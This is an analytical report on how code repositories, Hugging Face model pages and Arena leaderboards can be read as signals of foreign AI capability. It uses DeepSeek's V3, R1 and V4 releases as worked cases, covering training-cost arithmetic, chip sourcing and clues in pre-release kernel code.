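# Code repositories, model hubs and leaderboards as indicators of foreign AI capability

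## What repositories, model hubs and leaderboards record, and why analysts watch them

AI developers publish much of their work on a few public websites. They put software in code repositories, most of them on GitHub, and post finished models for download on model hubs. Hugging Face is the largest hub, and ModelScope is a Chinese one. Leaderboards rank the models by test scores or users' votes. Most of what appears on these sites is dated and open to anyone, so analysts can use them to start assessing a foreign laboratory's progress without its help and without waiting for a journal article.

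The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word from patterns in very large amounts of training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on the developer's own computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Analysts call the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date the frontier, and much of the interest in foreign developers is in how far behind it they are.

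### What each site records

A code repository stores software along with a history of its changes. Each recorded change to the files is called a commit. According to GitHub's glossary, a commit has a unique 40-character identifier and a record of who made the change and when, usually with a short message describing it. A developer's commits, read in order, can show how the work progressed, but they include only what the developer chose to publish. Only the owner and people the owner admits can see a private repository, so months of work can appear publicly in a single commit. Owners can also rewrite a public history with a "force push", which overwrites the copy on GitHub with the version on their own machine.

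GitHub also records how people interact with code. Strictly, a contributor is an outsider whose proposed changes the owners have accepted, but people commonly use the word for anyone who has worked on the project. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository that the new owner can change without affecting the original. A star is a bookmark. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, it helps a user find a repository again and shows appreciation to the maintainer, and many of GitHub's rankings depend on it.

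A model repository on Hugging Face holds the weight files, which are the model itself, and a small configuration file, usually named config.json, that lists the settings software needs to assemble the model, such as the type of design and the number of layers. It can also hold a model card, a page where the developer describes the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends covering the model's intended uses and limitations, how and on which datasets it was trained, and its evaluation results, but the developer decides what to include. A card can also give the source of a score. Hugging Face's example lists Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, with a score of 64.59 on a science-question test and a note that the figure came from a public leaderboard. Where there is no such note, readers should probably assume that the score is self-reported, meaning that the developer tested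 its own model.

Two Hugging Face counts, downloads and derivatives, are quoted more often than anything in the files. A download is in practice a request for a particular file, such as config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. A derivative is a model made by adapting another published model. The adaptation can be substantial, as when a company trains the model further on its own data, or slight, as when a hobbyist compresses the weights to fit a smaller computer. Hugging Face links a derivative to its parent through a "base model" field on the card, which the uploader also fills in. Researchers have used these links to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models on the site and finds lineages that vary widely in size and structure.

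Leaderboards come in two sorts. Some run every model through the same set of test questions and list the scores. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, relies on votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models they were; votes cast after the names appear do not count. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model *i* gets a strength *s*, and the method puts the chance that model A beats model B at

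P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

so that a model with twice its rival's strength should win two votes in three. The published ranking comes from the strengths that best fit all the votes together. It is a relative measure, and a model can drop down the list without getting any worse, simply because better ones have arrived. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million users a month.

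Arena also hosts unreleased models under codenames. "Nano-Banana", for instance, turned out in August 2025 to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. An observer may therefore be able to try a model before its developer announces it, but without knowing for certain who made it. A codenamed version joins the public ranking only if its developer releases it and it meets Arena's rules, so versions that a developer tried and dropped leave no public score.

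### How much faster: the case of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release sent the US stock market down sharply. The dates show which kinds of publication are fastest.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced DeepSeek-R1 and published its code and weights, along with a technical report on GitHub. The history of the licence file in DeepSeek's Hugging Face repository shows a commit from the same day with the message "Release DeepSeek-R1". The report, *Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, followed on 22 January as a preprint on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journal review. The peer-reviewed article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), came out in *Nature*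 on 17 September 2025, nearly eight months after the release.

The 240-day gap matters only to an analyst who waits for peer review, which most models never undergo. An analyst who reads preprints would have waited two days, and could have read substantially the same material in the technical report, which was on GitHub from the start. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review. By the time the peer-reviewed paper appeared, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, and other laboratories had spent much of the year trying to build on its methods.

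The peer-reviewed paper included information that the January release lacked. In it, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. At the reviewers' request, the company clarified what kinds of data it had used and said more about safety. Press reports in January had suggested that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this, though he thought other laboratories' replications made it plausible. An analyst could therefore learn what the model was and start testing it on 20 January, but it was harder to establish from the files how DeepSeek had made it and how much that had cost, and some of this still rests on the company's own statements.

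### Who uses these signals

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is one government body that uses these sources. In March 2026 it published *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by one of its analysts on China's habit of releasing models openly. One of the paper's main findings is that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other family. Luong also cites download data showing that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025, and Arena ranks showing that by October several Chinese developers had displaced Meta, until then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models.

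These numbers support an argument about diffusion: open release leads other people to adapt a model, their adaptations spread it further, and Chinese laboratories learn from one another's published work. The argument also includes a second loop in factories, where cheap models in daily use generate data that can improve later ones. A large number of derivatives is reasonable evidence of the first loop, but much weaker evidence of how good the best Chinese model is. Luong does not use it to judge the best model, and writes that the top closed American models remained a step ahead on important benchmarks.

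Luong also shows how widely two plausible counts can differ. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI models, found that China's open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the United States' grew from 213 to 622. In July 2025, China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509 and said that China had overtaken the United States. Luong does not resolve the discrepancy, but warns that some trackers count every adapted version as a separate model, which can greatly inflate a country's total if its developers adapt many models made by others.

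Think tanks maintain counts like Epoch AI's, and some have argued for closer monitoring. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. They want governments to follow several indicators in real time and compare them, because they consider no single one reliable. Their argument supports faster monitoring, but not necessarily of stars and downloads. The indicators they suggest are the length of task an AI system can finish alone, performance on privately held tests, and researchers' judgements of how much AI helps them. They are wary of public benchmarks, which often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years and whose questions leak into training data.

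Government testers use model hubs mainly to obtain the models themselves, and the counters on a model's page hardly matter to them. Once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can run it on their own machines without asking the developer. Luong cites one result of such testing, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's open models were more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

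### Capability, adoption, popularity and willingness to publish

Much of the confusion about these signals comes from using one number to measure four different things. Capability is what a model can do when tested. Adoption is how much people use it or build on it. Popularity is how much attention and approval it attracts. Willingness to publish is how much of its work the developer chooses to let others see.

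Download counts and capability often diverge. In the Commission staff's analysis, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face between 8 November and 8 December 2025 was Tarsier2-Recap-7b, a small video-captioning model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It did one useful job cheaply, and software that needs captions may download it repeatedly. Its rank may fairly reflect adoption, but it was not the most capable model in the world.

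Popularity is even weaker evidence of capability. A saved copy of R1's Hugging Face page shows 11,800 likes, but a like takes one click and commits the user to nothing. Arena votes are harder to classify because they partly reflect capability. Voters compare two answers, but they choose the one they prefer, which may be a wrong answer that reads well.

Willingness to publish is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it determines what there is to count. In Epoch AI's data, closed American models have always outnumbered open ones, while in China open models passed closed ones in 2023. The abundance of Chinese weights on a hub and the scarcity of the best American ones therefore reflect business strategy at least as much as skill. Luong leaves open whether China's strategy is a real preference or an adaptation to a shortage of advanced chips. Either way, the strategy could change, and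 a developer that stopped publishing would look inactive on Hugging Face while its models kept improving.

An analyst can ask three things about any signal: how early it came, which of the four things above it measured, and how hard it would be to distort. How early it came depends on the event it is compared with. R1's release commit came 240 days before the *Nature* article, but it gave no warning of the release because it was the release. Some signals are easy to distort. Anyone can add a star with one click, and the uploader of a derivative types in the name of its parent model. Distorting a self-reported score takes some care in choosing which tests to run and which results to print. Published weights are much harder to fake because anyone can run them, and a developer that wanted to pass off a weak model as a strong one would first have to get a strong one, its own or somebody else's.

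## DeepSeek V3 and R1: what the published files showed before the market reacted

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, as investors reacted, Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large models, lost half a trillion dollars in market value. Lyons (2025) writes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that a small table of training costs played a key role in the fall. The table had been public since 26 December 2024 in the technical report on V3, the model DeepSeek trained further to make R1.

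### From V2 to R1

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, was a mixture-of-experts model. Much of such a model is split into many small networks, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion, its active parameters, for each token, which made it cheap to train and run for its size. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) ranks it as the strongest open-weight mixture-of-experts model at the time. *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek* (Costello, 2025) puts it notably below Llama 3 70B, a conventional model that Meta had trained with much more computing power. An analyst who ranked laboratories by their best model in mid-2024 could reasonably have disregarded DeepSeek.

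V2 probably mattered more for introducing multi-head latent attention, a method that compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already processed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the memory saving at about 93% and reports that the method attracted the attention of many leading American laboratories. DeepSeek used the method again in V3 and R1.

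On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chatbot site. It said the model matched o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September, on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and promised to release open models soon (DeepSeek, 2024). It also reported that AIME scores rose steadily as the model spent longer reasoning, a pattern OpenAI had shown for o1. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that DeepSeek had shared no model card, no detailed benchmarks and no in-depth account of the model's design or training.

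Outsiders could still test the claim by typing in questions. A forum post, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, appeared the same day. Its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier and no longer knew what to think. A reader who tried the model that day reported in the discussion that it matched o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics, so the published scores did not look like benchmark-gaming. The reader also found that it understood a short story noticeably worse than the original GPT-4. One person's session is weak evidence, but it came from outside the company.

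DeepSeek posted the V3 weights on 25 December without explanation and added the report and model card a day later, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model nearly three times the size of V2, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report also mentions that DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and that the teacher was "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". DeepSeek did not release R1 itself until 25 days later.

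Independent evidence on V3 came from Arena within about a week. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, writing in Interconnects before R1 came out, reported in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that V3 had entered the top ten, above o1-mini, Grok 2 and recent versions of Gemini Pro. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) later plotted the Arena score of each country's best open-weight model over time, and V3 put China ahead of America in December 2024. V3 had only six days of December to collect votes, so an observer would probably have seen the change in lead around New Year. The comparison excludes closed models, and V3 did not rank first on Arena overall.

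R1 itself did better. On 24 January, three days before Nvidia's shares fell, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers, according to a screenshot in a later version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 tests, and o1 did better on six of them, by the count in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 30.1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, against 47.0 for o1, so Patel and colleagues go too far when they complain that it left out the benchmarks on which R1 did not lead.

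### Checking V3's training run from its report

Many people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 as cheaply as it said. An outsider can test the claim with a few numbers from the report and a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

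6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also reported that this main stage of training, called pre-training, took 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

The chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export controls. It has the H100's computing power but slower connections between chips. It is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format usually used for training. The claimed hours imply that each chip averaged about 35% of that rating, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the rating is twice as high, and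 the chips averaged about 17% of that higher rating. Epoch AI ran the same check, assumed a slower model of H800, and got 23%. None of the three results suggests that DeepSeek understated its hours, and Epoch AI thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

Willison noted on 26 December that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. That model is conventional and uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. The same calculation gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, almost identical to DeepSeek's speed, so DeepSeek was not getting extraordinary performance from its chips. V3 needed about an eleventh of the GPU hours because it had about an eleventh of the active parameters, and DeepSeek's achievement was to get such good results from so few of them.

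The check is worth doing because it can fail. If all 671 billion of V3's parameters had been used for every token, training in the same number of hours would have required about 6,200 trillion operations per second from each chip, more than six times its 16-bit rating. The result therefore depends most on the number of active parameters, which an outsider can confirm. Epoch AI took the dimensions from the configuration file on Hugging Face and multiplied 58 layers by 256 experts per layer and three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers per expert, which gives about 654 billion parameters. For each token, the model uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion parameters. It also uses the 17 billion or so parameters outside those experts, which brings the total to DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion.

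The token count and GPU hours are harder to confirm because both figures come only from DeepSeek. If the company had used twice the hours it claimed, its chips would have run at half the speed, and nothing in the published files would contradict that. The check shows that the claimed hours were enough to train the model, but not that DeepSeek used that number.

DeepSeek's later disclosures fit the estimate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's cluster of 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, which agrees with the "less than two months" in the original report. The paper also reports a speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip. The rule of thumb gave a figure about 11% lower, mainly because it ignores the computation used to relate each token to earlier ones.

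R1's own report gave outsiders much less information to work with, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. Epoch AI put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, roughly three times the later figure of $294,000. Its assumptions about the training were much less accurate. In this stage the model attempts each question many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used at each step and how many attempts the model made at each question. It took 1,024 and 64 from the company's earlier work, warning that this was its largest uncertainty. The later version of DeepSeek's paper gives 32 and 16. Over the whole run, Epoch AI had assumed roughly a hundred times too many attempts. Its cost estimate was closer, presumably because the chips ran far less efficiently than it supposed and the two errors largely cancelled.

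### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated its famous $5.576 million figure for training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the total, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and the final training that made it a usable assistant for $10,000. Directly below its cost table, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. The report does not say that DeepSeek rented its chips, or what the company paid for them.

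People then conflated two claims. Some suspected that DeepSeek had lied about the run, but Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting. Others took $5.6 million as the cost of building a company that could produce V3, which DeepSeek had never claimed. Interconnects had addressed this second claim before R1 appeared, estimating that the experiments leading up to V3 used two to four times the computing power of the reported run, or $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. It estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, partly because the report listed 139 technical authors. After the market fell, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to run them. They compared relying on the $6 million headline figure to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as its full cost.

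These larger figures are outsiders' estimates and cover different things, so they cannot be compared with one another, let alone with the $5.6 million. It is fairer to compare one training run with another. In a passage from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* quoted by BGR, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the cost of training its Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier at a few tens of millions of dollars. He describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal less cost. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost between four and seven times as much as V3. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold each year, so ordinary progress would explain much of the gap. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a rival, but the argument does not depend much on his exact number.

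The same confusion returned in September 2025, when the *Nature* paper published the $294,000 figure. That sum covered about 12 days of extra training on top of V3, but ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a projection that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion.

### Chips and data the files did not describe

The V3 report covers only the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for one training run. It does not give the company's total, and a weight file holds no record of the chips that produced it. Outsiders estimated the total, and their estimates changed as people repeated them. In November 2024, a comment under the post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* repeated a claim, attributed to someone at SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had over 50,000 H100s. Interconnects gave a range of 20,000 to 50,000 chips,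 measured in equivalents of the older and slower A100. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimated about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. They warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s, because the figure included versions made for China. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s.

The source of the chips is even harder to determine. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up DeepSeek, legally bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions. For newer chips, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* points to a robust black market in restricted chips and to companies' ability to use computers in other countries. DeepSeek could have produced the same V3 weights by either route. The later R1 paper added that DeepSeek had used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which confirms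 that it had more than the H800s in the cost tables.

The V3 report discloses little about its training data beyond describing the tokens as high-quality and diverse, and Willison remarked on the day that they were "not otherwise documented". This mattered because DeepSeek was suspected of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues believed that some of the data came from there. According to Interconnects, the charge had become hard to prove because so much text from ChatGPT was already on the open web. The later R1 paper partly supports this point. DeepSeek says there that V3's base model learned only from web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not include such text on purpose. Outsiders could not have checked any of this from the January files, and the later statement is still the company's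 own.

### Missing signals, or signals nobody weighed

The best evidence that the signals were there comes from people who wrote before R1's release. On the day the V3 report appeared, Willison called the training cost by far its most interesting detail. The same post quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared V3's GPU hours with Llama's and said the model would be a highly impressive piece of engineering under constraint if it held up in further tests. In Interconnects, Lambert went further and drew a sound inference about R1 from a public document, which proved correct. Having read that an R1-series model had helped to train V3, he wrote that V3's quality "makes me more optimistic about the reasoning model being the real deal".

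Others said much the same with hindsight. Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that people should have taken notice a month earlier, as Anthropic had. Patel and colleagues said they had been discussing DeepSeek for months. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. Epoch's account is the most useful of the three because others can look up the ingredients it names.

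There is a reasonable case that investors reacted only a week late, rather than a month. Until 20 January nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the full R1. The November preview came without weights or a paper, and the V3 report named the R1 series without giving its size or any scores. V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, but Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-4o dated from May 2024. A careful reader at New Year could have concluded that DeepSeek was very efficient but more than half a year behind the leaders, which would not clearly have justified selling Nvidia shares. R1 came only about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and that was new information.

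The two readings explain different parts of the surprise. R1's performance was partly hidden, though the preview two months earlier had shown roughly what was coming. The low training cost was already public. If Lyons is right that the V3 table helped cause the fall, investors were reacting to a figure published 32 days earlier, along with a note on what it left out.

Neither reading fully explains the timing of the reaction. Patel and colleagues note that Google had released a comparable reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, to very little excitement. The reaction to R1 came as attention to DeepSeek surged in late January. By the end of the month, they report, DeepSeek's daily traffic was well above that of Claude and even Gemini. Such a surge is hard to predict from weights and technical reports. Investors also inferred from the low cost of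 one training run that demand for chips would fall, a conclusion that was in none of the files. By 31 January, Patel and colleagues were reporting that H100 prices had risen.

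## DeepSeek V4: signs of a new model in public code three months before release

On 20 and 21 January 2026, a year after R1's release, outside developers found an unfamiliar name, "MODEL1", in FlashMLA, a code library that DeepSeek publishes on GitHub. TechNode reported that the name appeared beside "V32", the library's label for DeepSeek-V3.2, and that the find suggested a new flagship model. DeepSeek did release a new flagship, V4, on 24 April, about 93 days later, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) announced it the same day.

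*DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files. Those mentions could appear in at most 28 files, so 114 is presumably the total number of files in the repository. AI CERTs' *DeepSeek’s Silent MODEL1 Reveal Sparks Industry Debate* also dates the commits to 20 and 21 January, so outsiders found the name almost as soon as it appeared.

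### What FlashMLA does, and what changed in it

While a language model writes, it stores an entry in memory for every token it has read (the key-value cache) and compares each new token with those entries (attention). FlashMLA is a set of kernels, small and very fast programs that compute attention on Nvidia chips. It contains no weights, so nobody could have run V4 from it. But kernels this fast work only if they match the exact shape of a model's entries, so the library's code revealed that shape.

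DeepSeek's *FlashMLA*, the library's description page as it stood after the release of V3.2, sets out the older layout. Each entry has 512 numbers for the token's content and 64 for its position in the text. The content numbers take one byte each, in a format called FP8, while the position numbers keep two bytes for accuracy. Another 16 bytes hold scale factors, which the chip uses to restore the 8-bit numbers to their proper range. The MODEL1 code cuts the content part to 448 numbers and the scale factors to eight bytes, one of them unused:

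V3.2: 512 × 1 + 64 × 2 + 16 = 656 bytes

MODEL1: 448 × 1 + 64 × 2 + 8 = 584 bytes

*Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update*, by PaperAgent, puts the new layout at 576 bytes, not counting the scale factors. Each entry shrank from 576 numbers to 512, and the library distinguished the two models by that length alone.

MODEL1 kept V3.2's sparse attention, in which the model looks up a selection of the entries in its cache instead of all of them. The code could also read a second cache alongside the main one. It had an option for an "attention sink", a learned value that lets the model give little weight to the whole cache when nothing in it is relevant. It included kernels for models with 64 or 128 attention heads (comparisons that run in parallel) and for two generations of Nvidia chip, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H800) and its successor, Blackwell.

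### How the guesses turned out

Commentators combined these details with press reports and two methods DeepSeek's researchers had recently published. One, mHC, passes information between a model's layers along several parallel paths while keeping training stable. The other, Engram, stores common word patterns in a lookup table so that the model doesn't have to work them out each time. The fullest forecast is probably Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move*, published shortly before the expected launch. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows which guesses were right, and their accuracy depended largely on their source.

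| Guess about V4 | Where it came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture, not an update of V3.2 | Code | Right |
| Entries of 512 numbers | Code | Right |
| Support for Blackwell chips | Code | Right, but V3.2 had it too |
| Position information in the "values" | Code | Half right |
| mHC | DeepSeek's paper | Right |
| Engram | DeepSeek's paper and community talk | Wrong for V4 |
| Images and video | Press | Wrong; V4 handles only text |
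| Release in mid-February | Press | More than nine weeks out |

V4 closely matches the code. Its cache entries have 512 numbers, with the last 64 in a 16-bit format and the rest in FP8. It has an attention sink and keeps a separate, uncompressed set of entries for the 128 most recent tokens, which explains the second cache that PaperAgent had noticed. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models DeepSeek released, has 64 heads, and V4-Pro has 128. In hindsight, the two head counts look like a hint that two models were coming, but a weak one, because splitting a 128-head model between two chips also leaves 64 heads on each.

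The half-right guess was called "Value Vector Position Awareness". Each cache entry serves as both a "key", which the model compares with new tokens, and a "value", from which it reads information. In V3.2, the value leaves out the 64 position numbers. In MODEL1, all 512 numbers serve as both key and value, so the values do carry information about position, as a careful reader could have worked out from the lengths. Recode China AI took this for a new mechanism that would help the model track position in very long texts. According to V4's report, it is a side effect of using the same numbers for both roles, and DeepSeek adds a step afterwards to correct for it.

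Some of the supposed clues were old. *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, an article from Data Party THU, the account of a Tsinghua University data centre, relied on Google's Gemini model to read the commits. Both Data Party THU and Recode China AI listed a requirement for version 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software, and a speed of 350 trillion operations per second on a Blackwell B200, as signs of the new model. Both details were already on FlashMLA's description page for V3.2, which also covered sparse attention and FP8 storage. Data Party THU also misdescribed V3.2's 576 numbers as 448 plus 128, when they are 512 plus 64. GitHub shows which lines each commit added, so readers could have checked which features were new. The code did include something new for Blackwell. MODEL1 had its own 128-head kernel for that chip, whereas V3.2 had to run a 64-head kernel twice.

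The prediction that V4 would include Engram, a type of memory, was a different sort of error. Recode China AI wrote of references to Engram "throughout the codebase", but FlashMLA's main decoding and interface files contain none, and an attention library would be an unlikely place for them. Data Party THU attributed the idea to community discussions. V4's report leaves this kind of memory to future work. By September, Helix (2026) was describing an Engram memory of 196 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the forecasters were right about the company's direction but one release early.

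V4's largest change to attention would have been hard to see from the kernels. In some layers V4 merges every four tokens into a single entry and then selects the most relevant entries, and in others it merges every 128 tokens into one. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's, whereas the new layout in FlashMLA alone would have saved 11%. The merging happens before the entries reach the kernels, which is presumably why the code showed so little sign of it. A DeepSeek paper from February 2025 was a better guide. It described a method that combined compressed tokens, selected tokens and a window of recent ones, which is close to V4's design. Recode China AI summarised that paper but based its forecast on V3.2's attention plus mHC and Engram.

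The commits supported the claim that a model was coming, but the predicted February release date came from press reports. TechNode and Gülen both took it from earlier reports that DeepSeek was aiming for the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. V4 came out 66 days after that. Once the February date had passed, Recode China AI expected the model "this week", and in March some users mistook another company's anonymous model for V4.

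### Why support code comes before a launch

A weight file is no use without software to run it. Most companies that run open-weight models use shared, open-source programs such as vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each program needs code for every type of model it runs. The existing code usually still works if a developer changes only a model's size, but if the developer changes the attention method, somebody has to write new kernels, test them and fit them into each program. A developer who wants customers on the first day needs that work finished before the launch. Much of the work is public because outsiders propose changes to these programs through pull requests, which anyone can read while the maintainers review them.

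V4 had this support from the start. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced versions of SGLang and of a training program, Miles, built for V4's attention and for mHC. Engineers could hardly have written this code in a day. vLLM also announced support for both V4 models.

Alibaba's Qwen3 also appeared in public code before its release, but the interval was shorter. The company's engineers proposed code for it to Transformers in March 2025 and released the model at the end of April, a little over five weeks later. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but their different intervals are a reason not to infer a release date from a commit.

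Support code can also describe a model's design in considerable detail. In a file for a model called HY V4, vLLM developers explain that the model adds a learned attention sink for each head to DeepSeek-style sparse attention, and that without the new file vLLM would silently ignore the sink. The note also shows that the model's maker has adopted an attention method DeepSeek introduced, which is good evidence that ideas are spreading between laboratories, regardless of how good the model proves to be.

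Early support code can miss major improvements that do not involve a new architecture. A developer could train a far better model on more data with the same architecture, and the shared libraries would need few or no changes. Some of the most important releases may therefore have no early support code.

### Nvidia kernels and Ascend chips

A kernel for a particular chip shows that its author expects someone to run the model on that chip, but not who owns the chips. Customers and cloud companies around the world run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware, and Nvidia had contributed Blackwell kernels to FlashMLA in August 2025. A published speed is slightly stronger evidence, because somebody must have had a B200 to measure it, but that B200 could have been rented or borrowed. Kernels for running a model also reveal very little about the chips used to train it.

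Huawei's Ascend chips matter more to most analysts because they bear on whether China can do without Nvidia, but the repository contained almost no information about them. After V3.2, FlashMLA's description page linked to versions of the library for chips from five Chinese makers, including Moore Threads and Hygon, but not for Huawei's.

Before the release, outsiders heard about Huawei from the press. Recode China AI passed on reports that DeepSeek had given early access to V4 to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, and had withheld it from Nvidia and AMD. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* repeated this on release day, citing Reuters, which cited The Information. An analyst who treated these as separate confirmations might have been counting one report several times. Recode China AI also relayed a Financial Times account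 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia for training.

V4's technical report confirms a small part of this. DeepSeek writes that it tested one technique, for running a mixture-of-experts model across many chips, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and that the technique ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in ordinary use. The company published only the Nvidia version, so its repositories did not show the Ascend work even after the launch. Later documentation gives firmer evidence that V4 runs on Huawei's chips. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* lists settings for running the smaller model on 16 Ascend cards, with a limit of 200,000 tokens instead of the full million. It does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

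At launch, Nvidia could point to ready-made SGLang and vLLM instructions for running V4 on Hopper and Blackwell. This is compatible with the report that Nvidia had no early access. DeepSeek could have kept the weights from Nvidia while working with the open-source teams, and the attention kernels for Nvidia's chips had been on GitHub since January.

### How far to trust a name in a commit

The January code gave no parameter count, training data or test scores, and a mediocre model with the same attention design would have needed the same kernels. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.2, but nothing in FlashMLA indicated that size. The claim that V4 might beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding came from press accounts of internal tests. DeepSeek's own report put V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading closed models on reasoning.

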